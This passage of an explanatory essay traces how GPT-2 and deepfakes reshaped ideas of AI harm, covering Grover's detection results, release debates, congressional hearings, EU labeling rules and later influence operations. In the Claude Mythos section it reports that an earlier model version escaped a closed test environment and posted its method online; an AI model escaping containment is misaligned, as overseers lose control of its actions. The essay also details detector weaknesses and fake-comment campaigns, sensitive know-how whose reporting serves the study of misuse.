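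GPT-2 continues whatever text it receives, which gives a propagandist little control over what the article says. Grover divides an article into website, date, authors, headline and body. The user supplies some of these parts and Grover generates the rest. In one example, the researchers gave it a website, a date and an anti-vaccine headline. Grover generated the body, then an author's name, and finally a more realistic headline to fit the body.

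Zellers and colleagues paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rate 100 articles of each kind. Three workers read each article. Grover's imitations of ordinary news scored lower than real news, but its rewrites of articles from propaganda sites averaged 2.42 out of 3 for trustworthiness, compared with 2.19 for the originals.

The workers judged whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, so this rating mostly reflects style. Software trained on thousands of newspapers may well write more smoothly than the staff of a conspiracy website. The rewritten articles also matched their own headlines, dates and authors slightly less well than the originals did.

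To test detection, the researchers gave several programs a large supply of real news and 5,000 articles written by Grover. Their main result was that the largest Grover, converted into a detector, recognised its own articles with 92 percent accuracy, while the best other detectors reached 73 percent. Some of this gap comes from size, since the largest Grover had 1.5 billion parameters and the largest other detector had 355 million. When Grover and GPT-2 both had 355 million, Grover was right 79.5 percent of the time and GPT-2 70.1 percent, which narrowed the gap from 19 points to about 9.

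### The traces that sampling leaves

Grover's advantage comes from the way such programs pick words. Grover's software used nucleus sampling, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, p, and discards the rest. Top-k sampling instead keeps a fixed number of likely tokens. In the earlier example of the cake, a threshold of 0.95 would keep "oven", "fridge", "box" and "pan".

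People sometimes write a word that this filter would have discarded. If the model's probabilities matched human writing exactly, the chance that a person would write n tokens without ever doing so is pⁿ. With p at 0.96 and an article of 500 tokens, this is

0.96⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0000000014,

or about one in 700 million. A long article without a single such word almost certainly came from a machine. For a comment of 20 tokens the chance is 0.96²⁰, or 44 percent, so the absence of unlikely words proves nothing.

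A forger could turn the filter off, but this lets in odd words. Because the model has trained only on text by people, its predictions get worse after its own mistakes, and the text becomes stranger as it gets longer. Zellers and colleagues found that their detectors had the most trouble when p was between about 0.94 and 0.98, where the filter removes the worst choices without being too obvious.

A detector based on Grover assigns nearly the same probabilities as the generator, so it can estimate where the filter cut the list more reliably than a different model can. This makes Grover a good defence against long articles by similar programs, but it would probably be much less useful against the short fake comments that Zelikman had worried about when he defended OpenAI.

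### The case for releasing Grover

The team published Grover's code and the weights of its smaller versions in June 2019. It gave the largest version to more than 30 research teams that had applied for it, and later released it to everyone. Rowan Zellers, the lead researcher, gave three reasons for the release in *Why We Released Grover*, published in The Gradient.

He thought Grover could do little damage, because readers and software could still recognise its long articles and a propagandist would need a lot of human labour to keep it on message. He also pointed out that it was easy to copy. The largest version had cost about $35,000, apparently $25,000 for training and $10,000 for collecting the articles, and a serious attacker could afford to train something bigger. Finally, he said researchers needed the weights to build defences. He expected that letting them use the model only through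 a website would either fail to stop misuse or get in the way of their work.

The second reason weakens the third. If serious attackers train their own, larger models, defenders who have Grover are preparing for a weaker model than they will face. When the generator was larger than the detector, Grover's accuracy fell below 81 percent. Detectors also did no better than guessing when they had only 16 to 256 articles from the largest Grover to learn from. Adding articles from the middle-sized version raised their accuracy to about 78 percent, which supports Zellers's view that a similar generator helps, even if it is smaller. Grover also recognised 96 percent of news articles by GPT-2 without having trained on any, so it was useful for detecting more than its own output.

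The argument from defence is a good reason to give researchers the weights, but it doesn't require giving them to everybody, as the team's first policy showed. Zellers was unhappy with that policy because checking every applicant took time, and because his team had made up the rules by itself, so the next laboratory might choose completely different ones. He suggested that reviewers might study the code of a smaller model and vote on whether its makers should release the full model.

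### Two attempts to copy GPT-2

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but nobody had published a full-size model. Hugging Face, which develops language software, also decided not to release the large version, and the start-up AI21 Labs published only a 345M version of its own text generator. OpenAI saw such decisions as a sign that laboratories could coordinate, though the companies may also have had commercial reasons to keep their best models private.

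Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, was the first person to announce a public copy. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) explained that he had never worked with this kind of model or processor before. Google lent him the processors free through a programme for researchers. He spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money, and lost many of those hours to a crash caused by a feature that Google had documented but never implemented.

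On 6 June Leahy published a long essay defending his plan to release the model on 1 July, and asked readers to talk him out of it. He spoke with OpenAI staff for an hour but remained unconvinced. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, persuaded him that the precedent mattered more than GPT-2 itself. The researcher argued that somebody would eventually build a truly dangerous system, and that by then researchers should be used to delaying a release when a colleague has safety concerns, even if those concerns sometimes prove wrong. On 13 June Leahy announced that he would keep the model private.

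Meanwhile, Leahy had found with OpenAI's help that his copy was far worse than the original, as he reported in *Addendum* (2019), so there was little to withhold. Its perplexity on LAMBADA, which tests how well a model predicts a passage's last word, was 109.47, against 8.63 for GPT-2. He doubted that it wrote even as well as the smallest GPT-2, though he thought someone might still use it as a shortcut to a better model. As he said himself, his decision to withhold it was mostly symbolic. His failure to match GPT-2 is more informative about the delay than that decision. He had the published description of the model and at least as much computing power as OpenAI, but differences in the training set-up still spoiled the result.

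Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University who also had no experience with language models, succeeded that August. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues published the weights of a 1.5B model days after OpenAI released its 774M version, and reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most tests. Google again provided the computing free, but they valued it at about $50,000, the same as Howard's February estimate for a single training run. They argued that if two beginners could do this, many other people could too, and that defenders might as well have the model.

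They had a large advantage over Leahy because they adapted the Grover team's published code and kept most of its training settings, which that team had already tested on a similar amount of text. OpenAI had withheld its training code, but this mattered little once another laboratory published an equivalent, because one developer can delay access only while other capable groups also wait.

AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists the Brown model as a demonstration that a bad actor with enough skill and computing power could have copied GPT-2. The model is good evidence of that, but weaker evidence that a bad actor would have made the effort. Google might not have lent its processors to a spammer, and $50,000 would pay people to write 125,000 comments at the 40 cents per comment assumed earlier.

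### "No strong evidence of misuse"

When OpenAI published the full model in November, it wrote that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its staff had monitored the kinds of online communities where people organise abuse and disinformation. They found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that the discussion had declined by the middle of May, and that the people involved seemed to understand little about machine learning. They thought press coverage of the February announcement had prompted the discussion, which would mean that OpenAI's warning briefly increased interest in misusing the model, though mainly among people who lacked the skills to do it.

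Watching forums is a reasonable way to learn about the two lower tiers of attackers, who often ask for help and show off their results, but it reveals very little about state agencies. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged this and added that they knew of several governments that had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. OpenAI also had no good way to look for the results of misuse, because it did not run the social networks or email services where synthetic messages would appear, and its detector was too inaccurate to search them.

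How reassuring the finding is therefore depends on how likely OpenAI was to notice misuse. Suppose someone had thought in February that there was a 30 percent chance of serious misuse by November. If the monitoring would catch nine cases in ten, finding nothing should lower that estimate to

(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7) ≈ 4 percent.

If it would catch one case in five, the 0.1 becomes 0.8 and the estimate falls only to about 26 percent. A catch rate of nine in ten may be roughly right for amateurs who talk in public, but even one in five is probably too high for intelligence services.

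The finding also applies mostly to the smaller models. Until November, only OpenAI, its partners and a few others had the full GPT-2, so its absence from spam forums is unsurprising.

It is harder still to say whether the delay prevented any misuse, because nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February. The best evidence comes from August to November, when anyone could download a 1.5B copy from Brown and the 774M model, whose text readers found almost as credible as the full model's. If attackers had been waiting for a good enough generator, some should have started then, but OpenAI saw no sign of it. Attackers may have needed more than a few months to build something, but it seems more likely that GPT-2 was not yet worth the trouble, though people did misuse later, better models. GPT-2 wandered off topic and was hard to steer, and people could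 write the same things cheaply.

The delay did give researchers time. According to the Stanford report, OpenAI hoped to use it to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. OpenAI published informal checks for gender, racial and religious bias, which it described as not comprehensive. To prepare for misuse, it built a detector that fell short of the company's own standard. Nobody measured how far society had adapted. The Cornell and Middlebury studies were the clearest gain. Researchers could have done them after a full release, but the results would have come too late to affect the decision to release the full model.

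About three months passed between one GPT-2 model and the next. Irene Solaiman, who led OpenAI's report, later wrote in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) that substantial research on a system's social effects takes at least several weeks, and sometimes years. A developer also has to keep the weights secure during that time. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only as an online service, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

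## How the two episodes changed the idea of an AI harm

Before late 2017, people who feared AI mostly worried about what machines would do or decide. By the end of 2019, many also feared that malicious people could use AI to produce text, speech and images. The claim that deepfakes and GPT-2 caused this change has four parts, some better supported than others.

| | Before late 2017 | By the end of 2019 |
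|---|---|---|
| The harm | What a system does or decides | What a system produces |
| Who causes it | A careless designer, or an office that trusts a biased score | A malicious user |
| Who suffers | The person the decision is about, bystanders, or everyone | The person a fake depicts, or the public it deceives |
| Where to stop it | Design, testing and official use | The decision to release the system |

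Dario Amodei's work fits this pattern. In 2016 he was the first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which dealt with accidents. Three years later he helped write OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, which warned about deliberate misuse. OpenAI also continued its research on accidents after it took up this new concern.

The distinction between deciding and producing is less sharp than the table suggests, because a COMPAS risk score is also a program's output. But the score hurt a defendant only if a court acted on it, so changing how courts used scores could limit the harm. A deepfake does its damage when other people watch it, even if no official acts on it.

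### The hearing of June 2019

On 13 June 2019, the House Intelligence Committee held a public hearing on deepfakes. Its chairman, Adam Schiff, began by recalling his fear during the 2016 election that Russian hackers would mix forgeries with the stolen documents they published. Forging a document doesn't require machine learning, so Schiff was extending an existing fear to deepfakes.

In *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"* (2019), a House Intelligence Committee transcript, Schiff listed video, images, audio and text together as media that AI can manipulate. He showed a clip of a journalist's cloned voice telling his mother that he had a virus, and four portraits of people who did not exist. He then imagined a fake video of a candidate taking a bribe, an invented recording of two world leaders, and a troll farm (an office whose staff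 post propaganda under false names) flooding social networks with machine-written news. The troll farm's articles need not imitate anyone's face or voice, but Schiff presented them as part of the same danger.

Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told the committee that the combined subject was synthetic media, which could be video, images, audio or text. Clark (2019), in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, put GPT-2 under the heading "OpenAI's experience with fake media". He also admitted that OpenAI did not know how to gather systematic evidence about the threat, or how to weigh it against the model's usefulness to science.

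Video and text were worth discussing together because both kinds of software make faking easier, and a skilled propagandist could combine them. David Doermann, who had run a Defense Department research programme on manipulated media, worried that someone could invent an entire event, with pictures from several angles, video that seemed to come from different devices, and matching text.

Deepfakes and machine-written text were grouped under the same heading, but a deepfake usually has an identifiable victim who may be able to sue, while a thousand machine-written comments on a proposed regulation may impersonate nobody. Danielle Citron, the law professor who had helped popularise the idea of the liar's dividend, told the committee that she was drafting a law against harmful false impersonation. Such a law would have fit Rana Ayyub's case but done little about the comments.

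Blaming content for the harm also turned part of the debate about AI into a debate about free speech. Citron said that websites should have taken down the slowed video of Nancy Pelosi. Jim Himes, a Democrat on the committee, called her view one of the scarier things he had heard that morning, because people had satirised politicians for centuries and politicians richly deserved it. Citron later explained that the Supreme Court protects many lies but allows the government to regulate lies that cause certain kinds of harm, such as defamation. Critics of COMPAS had faced this difficulty much less, because a risk score does not express anyone's political opinion.

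The committee asked mostly about social networks, detection, labels and foreign governments, and spent little time on whether developers should release their systems. Chris Stewart, a Republican, did ask whether the algorithms that create deepfakes should be open source. Doermann answered mainly about his own detection programme, which he had kept open so that more people could use its tools. Stewart hesitantly accepted the answer, mainly because he thought adversaries would get the technology anyway.

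Clark described staged release and OpenAI's partnerships as prototypes for new norms, but he wrote that controlling the spread of AI was "difficult-by-default". He suggested other defences. For example, telephone scams with cloned voices would be harder if criminals could not fake the number they were calling from. The idea that misuse was best stopped at the release decision therefore had more support among AI researchers than in Congress.

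### Elections and sexual abuse

Citron brought up Rana Ayyub, the victim the committee discussed in most detail. Denny Heck, a Democrat, asked whether the same attack would be a crime in the United States. Citron said it might count as cyberstalking, but cyberstalking required repeated acts by one person. In an online mob, one person posts a picture of a woman, another adds her home address, and a third writes that she is available for sex. Citron agreed that whoever started the attack would probably escape prosecution.

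Mike Quigley, another Democrat, asked about individuals and small businesses. Citron replied that when a search for someone's name brings up a sexual deepfake, the video becomes part of that person's CV. Yet AP's report on the hearing, *'Deepfakes' called new election threat, with no easy fix* (2019), mentioned only the election threat in its headline.

Chandell Gosse and Jacquelyn Burkell found in *Politics and Porn* (2020) that journalists raised four problems with deepfakes, though not with equal emphasis: they were too easy to make and spread, they created false beliefs, they undermined politics, and they were sexual content made without consent. Nearly all the deepfakes that Deeptrace counted in 2019 were of this last kind. Karin Wahl-Jorgensen and Matt Carlson called their 2021 study of the coverage *Conjecturing Fearful Futures*, and most of what Congress heard about elections could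 also fairly be called conjecture.

Political fears did not completely displace concern about sexual abuse. Virginia's law against fake sexual images took effect less than three weeks after the hearing, and California passed laws on both subjects. The political fears may even have drawn some attention to the women, since an intelligence committee would hardly have met to discuss pornography alone. But they influenced which remedies people asked for. The most popular were detection and labels, which help a deceived voter much more than a woman whose colleagues have watched a fake video of her.

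### Rules for publishing research

GPT-2 had more influence on how AI researchers thought about publishing. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit of technology companies, universities and civil-society groups, held a dinner with OpenAI in early 2019 to discuss publishing. In June the two began a joint project on publication norms, according to OpenAI.

The following month, *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) tried to move the argument beyond a choice between open and closed. It distinguished three ways research can help an attacker. A product hazard is software that anyone can run, such as FakeApp. A data hazard takes more skill to use, such as code or the weights of GPT-2. An attention hazard is only an idea, such as using a cloned voice in a telephone scam.

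Reducing one of these hazards can make another worse. A researcher who keeps quiet about voice cloning gives fewer scammers the idea, but telephone companies may not act against faked phone numbers until the public is alarmed. OpenAI had faced this problem with GPT-2, when its warning seems to have briefly increased interest in misusing the model.

Ovadya and Whittlestone also described the steps between an invention and its regular misuse. A swindler has to hear about voice cloning and believe that it will help him. He then needs the software and somebody who can run it, and it has to fit into the way he already works. It also has to bring in enough money for him to continue. A technology that nobody has misused yet may be at the start of this path or one step from the end, so a statement such as OpenAI's "no strong evidence of misuse" does not show how close misuse is. Once a tool is easy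 to use and profitable, it is very hard to take away, an effect that Ovadya and Whittlestone called the access ratchet.

Ovadya and Whittlestone set out three choices: what to release, when, and to whom. A laboratory could publish a paper without the weights, wait until another group has reproduced the result, or give the model only to organisations that have passed an audit. It could also combine these options, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. They did not recommend any one combination.

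They acknowledged the difficulties. Two harmless papers may be dangerous in combination. Progress may come in such small steps that no single paper is obviously the one to withhold. A field's central goal may be open to abuse. For example, a program that converses convincingly can comfort lonely people or manipulate them. If one laboratory withholds its work, a competitor may publish similar work.

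Their example of successful restraint has this last weakness. They pointed out that the makers of Face2Face had not shared their code, and that three years later nobody had turned the technique into an easy-to-use product, which made harmful use much less likely. But amateurs had meanwhile found a different way to alter faces, and FakeApp had made it easy. Keeping the Face2Face code private protected people only from that technique.

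In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, began to require authors to discuss the broader impact of their work. Researchers with purely theoretical papers could write that this requirement did not apply. For 2021 the conference introduced a checklist that covered effects on society, research ethics and whether others could reproduce the results.

The Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) described both the GPT-2 release and the NeurIPS statement as pilots. The Partnership made six recommendations. It asked researchers to report more about their work, including its possible consequences, and to make such discussion normal. It asked research managers to consider consequences earlier and to commend staff who found problems. It asked conferences to include consequences in peer review and to set up a separate review for risky papers. The recommendations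 were not binding, and the Partnership acknowledged that AI research sometimes bypasses peer review. OpenAI, for example, posted the GPT-2 paper on its own website.

The Partnership was also concerned with much more than malicious users. Its examples of heavily criticized research included programs meant to predict people's sexual orientation or trustworthiness from their faces. An employer who sincerely believes in such a program can do harm by using it. The idea of reviewing research before publication therefore came to cover harms other than the malicious use that had led OpenAI to try it.

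### GPT-3 and structured access

Staged release did not catch on. OpenAI's next language model, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the largest GPT-2. In June 2020 the company began to offer its new models through an online service. A customer's program sends text to OpenAI's computers, which run the model and send back the continuation, so the weights never leave the company. Toby Shevlane, whose thesis examined how AI researchers share their work, helped name such arrangements "structured access".

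This method deals with the access ratchet better than staged release does. OpenAI could not recall a downloaded GPT-2 file, but it could close a GPT-3 customer's account, and it said it would do so for harassment, spam, radicalisation or astroturfing. It could also see what customers asked the model to write, whereas with GPT-2 it could only read internet forums for signs of misuse.

Structured access prevents outside researchers from examining the weights, which critics had also complained about with GPT-2. One company decides who may use the model and for what, and OpenAI began charging users for access. Like staged release, structured access limits misuse only until someone publishes a comparable model.

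The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* describes how the industry came to prefer testing a model, adding safeguards and then releasing it. Some developers, such as Meta with its LLaMA models, also shared the weights. In a 2019 comment quoted in the article, Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, doubted that staged release was useful for a model so easy to copy but thought it might set a precedent.

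### Lists of harms and the developer's part

In December 2021, Laura Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, published *Ethical and Social Risks of Harm from Language Models*, one of the first broad classifications of its kind. They described 21 risks in six groups:

- discrimination, exclusion and toxic language
- leaks of private or sensitive information
- false or misleading information
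- malicious uses
- harms from the way people interact with conversational systems
- damage to jobs and the environment, and unequal access to the benefits

Most of the 21 risks in their classification concern the text that a model produces, so by then researchers clearly treated output as a source of harm. The classification gives much weaker support to the part of the claim about malicious use, because only four of the risks come under that heading: disinformation, fraud, help with cyberattacks or weapons, and surveillance or censorship. Nearly all the others can occur without anyone intending harm. For example, a model may repeat a slur from its training text or give a patient bad medical advice.

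In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues had already described a language model as a system that strings together pieces of text according to how often they occur together, without reference to meaning. They argued that models trained on huge, poorly documented collections of web pages absorb the prejudices in those pages, and that training uses a great deal of energy.

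Bender and colleagues used GPT-2 as one of their examples. OpenAI, not a malicious user, had chosen to let Reddit users' votes determine the model's training pages. A 2016 survey had found that 67 percent of American Reddit users were men and 64 percent were aged 18 to 29. Bender and colleagues wanted developers to spend more on selecting and documenting their data, and to consider the risks before building a model.

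Their argument can also be used to object to the whole discussion of misuse. If the person at fault is always a stranger who downloads the model, the company that built it looks like a responsible guardian, and nobody asks whether it should have built the model or trained it on those pages. The GPT-2 debate was open to this criticism because it was mostly about what to do once the model existed, although OpenAI did publish some informal checks for bias. Ovadya and Whittlestone noticed the gap and wrote that the choice of what to research was also crucial, and that publication might not be the most important place to act.

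Worrying about malicious users doesn't have to excuse developers, however. A developer that withholds a model because strangers might abuse it is treating itself as partly responsible for what they do. Bender and colleagues themselves warned that extremists could use language models to produce large amounts of propaganda. The European Union's ban on systems that produce intimate images without consent, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also makes developers answerable for "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The objection is still a fair criticism of the arguments of 2019, in which OpenAI mostly decided for itself how far its responsibility went.

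### Labels in European law

The European Union's AI Act turned the concern about synthetic media into legal duties. Its *Article 50* requires anyone who uses an AI system professionally to make a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial. For an obviously artistic, satirical or fictional work, a notice that does not spoil the audience's enjoyment is enough.

The Act defines a deepfake more broadly than most people do. In the wording reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, the definition covers realistic false images, audio or video of existing people, and also of objects, places and events. A convincing fake picture of a burning landmark would count even if it showed no people.

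Under a separate rule for text, publishers must label AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility, as the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* explains. For example, a newspaper does not have to label a machine-written report on an election if its editor has checked it and taken responsibility for it.

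Companies that provide the generators must also mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that software can read, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act*. This covers some cases that a visible label would miss, because the mark is there even if the user wants to hide the content's origin. A determined user may still be able to remove it.

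Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The law firm Cobalt notes that generators on the market before that date have until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking requirement. Companies that break the rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, according to another law firm, Faegre Drinker (2026).

These rules fit the idea that harm lies in what a system produces, but they fit the other parts of the claim less well. The duties apply whether or not anyone means harm. They take effect when a system produces content or a user publishes it, so they don't depend on a decision to withhold the system. They also protect the public from deception much more than they protect the person shown in a sexual deepfake. The Act's duties for users exclude purely personal activity, so they probably wouldn't cover a hobbyist like the man who posted the first deepfakes.

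### Other explanations

The 2016 election is the most obvious alternative cause, but it does not explain why AI researchers began to ask whether they should publish their own models. The complaints it produced were mainly about Russia and social networks. It did make deception of the public an urgent subject before most people had heard of deepfakes, and Schiff's opening statement moves directly from the election to deepfakes. Without the election, Congress might have paid much less attention to face-swapped video.

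That idea came largely from biology and computer security. In late 2011, an American advisory board asked two journals to leave out details of experiments that had made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The board later changed its mind, and the journals published the papers in 2012. The Partnership on AI studied this dispute. In written testimony, Clark named gene editing, nuclear weapons and risky experiments on viruses as fields from which AI researchers could learn. OpenAI had taken the phrase "responsible disclosure" from security research.

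Brundage and colleagues had proposed borrowing such practices in their 2018 report on malicious use. The report grew out of a workshop in February 2017, about nine months before the first deepfakes appeared on Reddit. This is good evidence that the idea did not originate with GPT-2, though GPT-2 led large numbers of AI researchers to argue about it.

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, probably introduced more people to the risks of machine-written text than GPT-2 did, but it came too late to have started the change. By then NeurIPS had required its impact statements, Weidinger and colleagues had published their list, and the European Commission had proposed, in April 2021, a duty to label deepfakes. That proposal covered only images, audio and video. Lawmakers added the rule on text during later negotiations, and ChatGPT may well be the reason.

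The separate effect of deepfakes and GPT-2 is a matter of judgment, because we can't observe the same years without them. The election and the older debates on dangerous research explain much of the fear that the public would be deceived and much of the interest in controlling publication. Concern about the people whose faces appear in fakes came instead from the Reddit clips, and from the women and reporters who described the harm the clips did.

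### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic, an AI company that Clark and Amodei had helped found after leaving OpenAI, announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but did not offer it to the general public. The Decoder treated the decision as a repeat of OpenAI's approach to GPT-2. Its article begins by claiming that OpenAI had declared GPT-2 "too dangerous to release", a phrase that came from headline writers in 2019.

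The stated danger was now cyberattacks. Anthropic said that the model had found thousands of serious flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and it let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it. The model could also write programs to exploit such flaws. In a test on Firefox, it produced 181 working attacks, while Anthropic's previous model had produced two in several hundred attempts.

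Anthropic gave access to Mythos Preview to partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations, so they could find and repair flaws in important software. It planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model before making models as capable as Mythos Preview widely available.

The evidence was better than it had been for GPT-2, because the maintainers of OpenBSD can check whether a flaw exists, while the claim that a fake article would mislead many people is a matter of opinion until somebody tests it. The overall figures still came from Anthropic. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, had independently noticed that AI-written reports of flaws had suddenly stopped being laughable, but he was describing a general trend, not this model. Simon Willison, a software developer and commentator, wrote that calling a model too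 dangerous to release was "a great way to build buzz", but he expected that the caution was justified this time. He also pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 already had a strong reputation for finding flaws, so Anthropic's restraint might gain as little time as OpenAI's had.

Fears had moved back towards harm that a system does directly, such as breaking into a computer, which doesn't require persuading anybody. Malicious users were still the main concern, but Anthropic also reported that an earlier version of the model had escaped from a closed test environment and posted details of its method on public websites. This is closer to the accidents that Amodei had written about in 2016.

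The decision to hold the model back was the clearest link with GPT-2. It made more sense in 2026 because Anthropic's partners could use the delay to fix the flaws before attackers found them, whereas no similar fix can protect readers from misleading text.

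## Machine-written text and influence operations after 2019

When OpenAI finished releasing GPT-2 in November 2019, it had found no strong evidence of misuse. Spammers, propagandists and spies later used much better text generators, but there is still little evidence that people misused GPT-2 itself.

### A thousand comments on Medicaid

The best-documented attack with GPT-2 was a demonstration. In October 2019, Idaho was asking the federal government for permission to add work requirements to Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Officials must invite and consider public comments on such requests. In *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished*, Weiss describes using GPT-2 to produce more than half of the comments submitted.

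Max Weiss, a Harvard student, fine-tuned the 124M model on 18,896 comments about similar plans in 17 other states, after changing the names of the states and governors to Idaho's. The model produced 179,034 different comments. He read 2,082 of them, kept 1,001 that were coherent and relevant, and had a program on an old laptop submit them over four days. The website seems to have blocked his IP address after 897 comments, so he sent the rest through computers in Seattle and Frankfurt. His comments made up 55 percent of the 1,810 submitted. He then told the agency which ones were his and withdrew them.

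Weiss also paid people online to guess which comments came from his program. The 108 who had passed a test on obvious examples were right 49.6 percent of the time, about what chance would give. This result depends on his selection of the comments. In an email to a public mailing list, he wrote that he could not have sent 1,000 unselected comments and had them all pass as human. But he kept about half of what he read, so at 15 seconds a comment, the reading would have taken less than nine hours.

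The experiment supports Eric Zelikman's prediction that GPT-2 would be better suited to short fake comments than to long articles. It also raises doubts about the policy of staged release, because Weiss finished six days before OpenAI published the 1.5B model and needed only the smallest one, which had been online since February.

It doesn't show that fake comments would change a decision, since officials are supposed to weigh arguments rather than count them. But some of the comments could have counted as evidence, such as one written as if by someone who had been a social worker in Idaho for over 35 years.

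People could also flood a public consultation without a language model. New York's attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on net neutrality in 2017 were fake, and that one college student had submitted 7.7 million of them. GPT-2's advantage was that it could vary the wording, which Zelikman had warned about.

### Suspected abuse of GPT-2

In 2021 the computer scientists Guillaume Cabanac, Cyril Labbé and Alexander Magazinov found hundreds of scientific papers containing odd phrases, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for artificial intelligence. Most of these phrases probably came from software that swaps words for synonyms to hide plagiarism. The three also ran abstracts through OpenAI's GPT-2 detector and got high scores for many in one journal, *Microprocessors and Microsystems*. These scores suggest that some authors used a generator but don't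 prove it, because the detector may also give high scores to text garbled by other software.

No published investigation seems to have tied a large spam or propaganda campaign to GPT-2. Some abuse probably went unnoticed, but within a year or two anyone could get a much better model.

### Generated faces

The first large influence operation known to have used synthetic media used it for profile photographs. On 20 December 2019 Facebook removed a network of 610 accounts, 89 pages and 156 groups that mostly supported Donald Trump. Facebook linked the network to The BL, a news outlet it associated with the Epoch Media Group, which denied the connection. Researchers from the company Graphika and the Atlantic Council, a think tank, found that dozens of the accounts had profile photographs made by a generative adversarial network.

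An image search may expose a fake account that uses a stolen photograph by finding the real person, but a newly generated face has no original to find. However, the generators of the time had trained on portraits that software had cropped to put the eyes in the same place, so the faces they produced had the same alignment. An investigator could overlay many profile pictures and see that the eyes lined up.

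About 55 million accounts followed at least one of the network's pages. The network had also spent about $9.5 million on advertising, so the faces can't explain that audience. They were a cheap way to make the accounts look real, and they became common. Yang, Singh and Menczer estimated in 2024 that at least 0.02 to 0.04 percent of active Twitter profiles used an AI-generated face, or around 10,000 accounts on any day.

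### Misleading news

Misleading news was the first misuse on the list that OpenAI published with GPT-2. The best study of this misuse is about DCWeekly, a website with links to Russia that posed as a Washington news outlet. Its operators began using a language model in 2023, mainly to rewrite other outlets' articles with a political slant. They sometimes published parts of their instructions to the model by mistake.

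*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compared the site's articles from before and after the change. The study examined nearly 23,000 articles and found that the site had about doubled its output, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*. Survey respondents found the newer articles about as persuasive as the older ones.

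DCWeekly had its most successful story in late 2023, when it helped to spread a false claim that associates of Ukraine's president had bought two yachts with American aid. Some members of Congress repeated the claim. People, rather than a language model, had invented the story and forged documents to support it. The rewritten articles may have helped indirectly by making the site look like a working newspaper.

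Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a commercial operation that worked in a similar way. According to the report, a French advertising agency called LKM Company used Anthropic's Claude models to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. The operators often had Claude rewrite one real story with opposite political slants for different audiences. On one day in September 2025, the sites published nearly identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. About 70 accounts on X (formerly Twitter) promoted the articles, and more than 250 others, many with generated profile photographs, commented on them.

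Many machine-written news sites exist only to earn advertising money, as the Veles sites did in 2016. NewsGuard, which rates news websites, had counted 1,271 of these mostly automated sites by May 2025, up from 49 two years earlier.

### Impersonation

A letterhead or a plausible biography is often enough to impersonate someone in writing, and a good imitation of their style is rarely needed. A language model can then supply fluent text in whatever language the victim reads.

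OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers one operation from Iran and one from Russia. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, supposedly from Western countries, and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and write emails offering them to editors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that almost 100 articles appeared in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. The Russian operators claimed to have impersonated a regional education authority in Peru.

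These false identities belonged to invented people and an institution, but Anthropic also found a case in which someone had cloned a real activist's account and used it to hold live conversations with his contacts inside Iran. This is more dangerous than a false byline, because a contact who trusts the account may reveal something that puts people at risk of arrest.

Academics have also deceived people this way. From late 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich used language models to post more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. Some were written as if by a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. The forum's users had not agreed to take part in the experiment, and after protests the researchers decided not to publish the results.

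### Abusive and faked posts

The clearest case of automated abuse was partly a stunt. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, fine-tuned an open model called GPT-J on more than three years of posts from the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for racism. GPT-J came from EleutherAI, which Connor Leahy had helped found after trying to copy GPT-2. Kilcher called his version GPT-4chan and used bots to post its output on the same board. By his account, they posted about 15,000 times in one day, more than a tenth of the board's traffic.

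Some users became suspicious because so many posts came from the Seychelles, where Kilcher's connection appeared to be. He also put the model online for download through Hugging Face, which soon blocked access. Hundreds of researchers signed a statement condemning the project. Kilcher replied that nobody had shown any harm, and that the board was already full of such posts.

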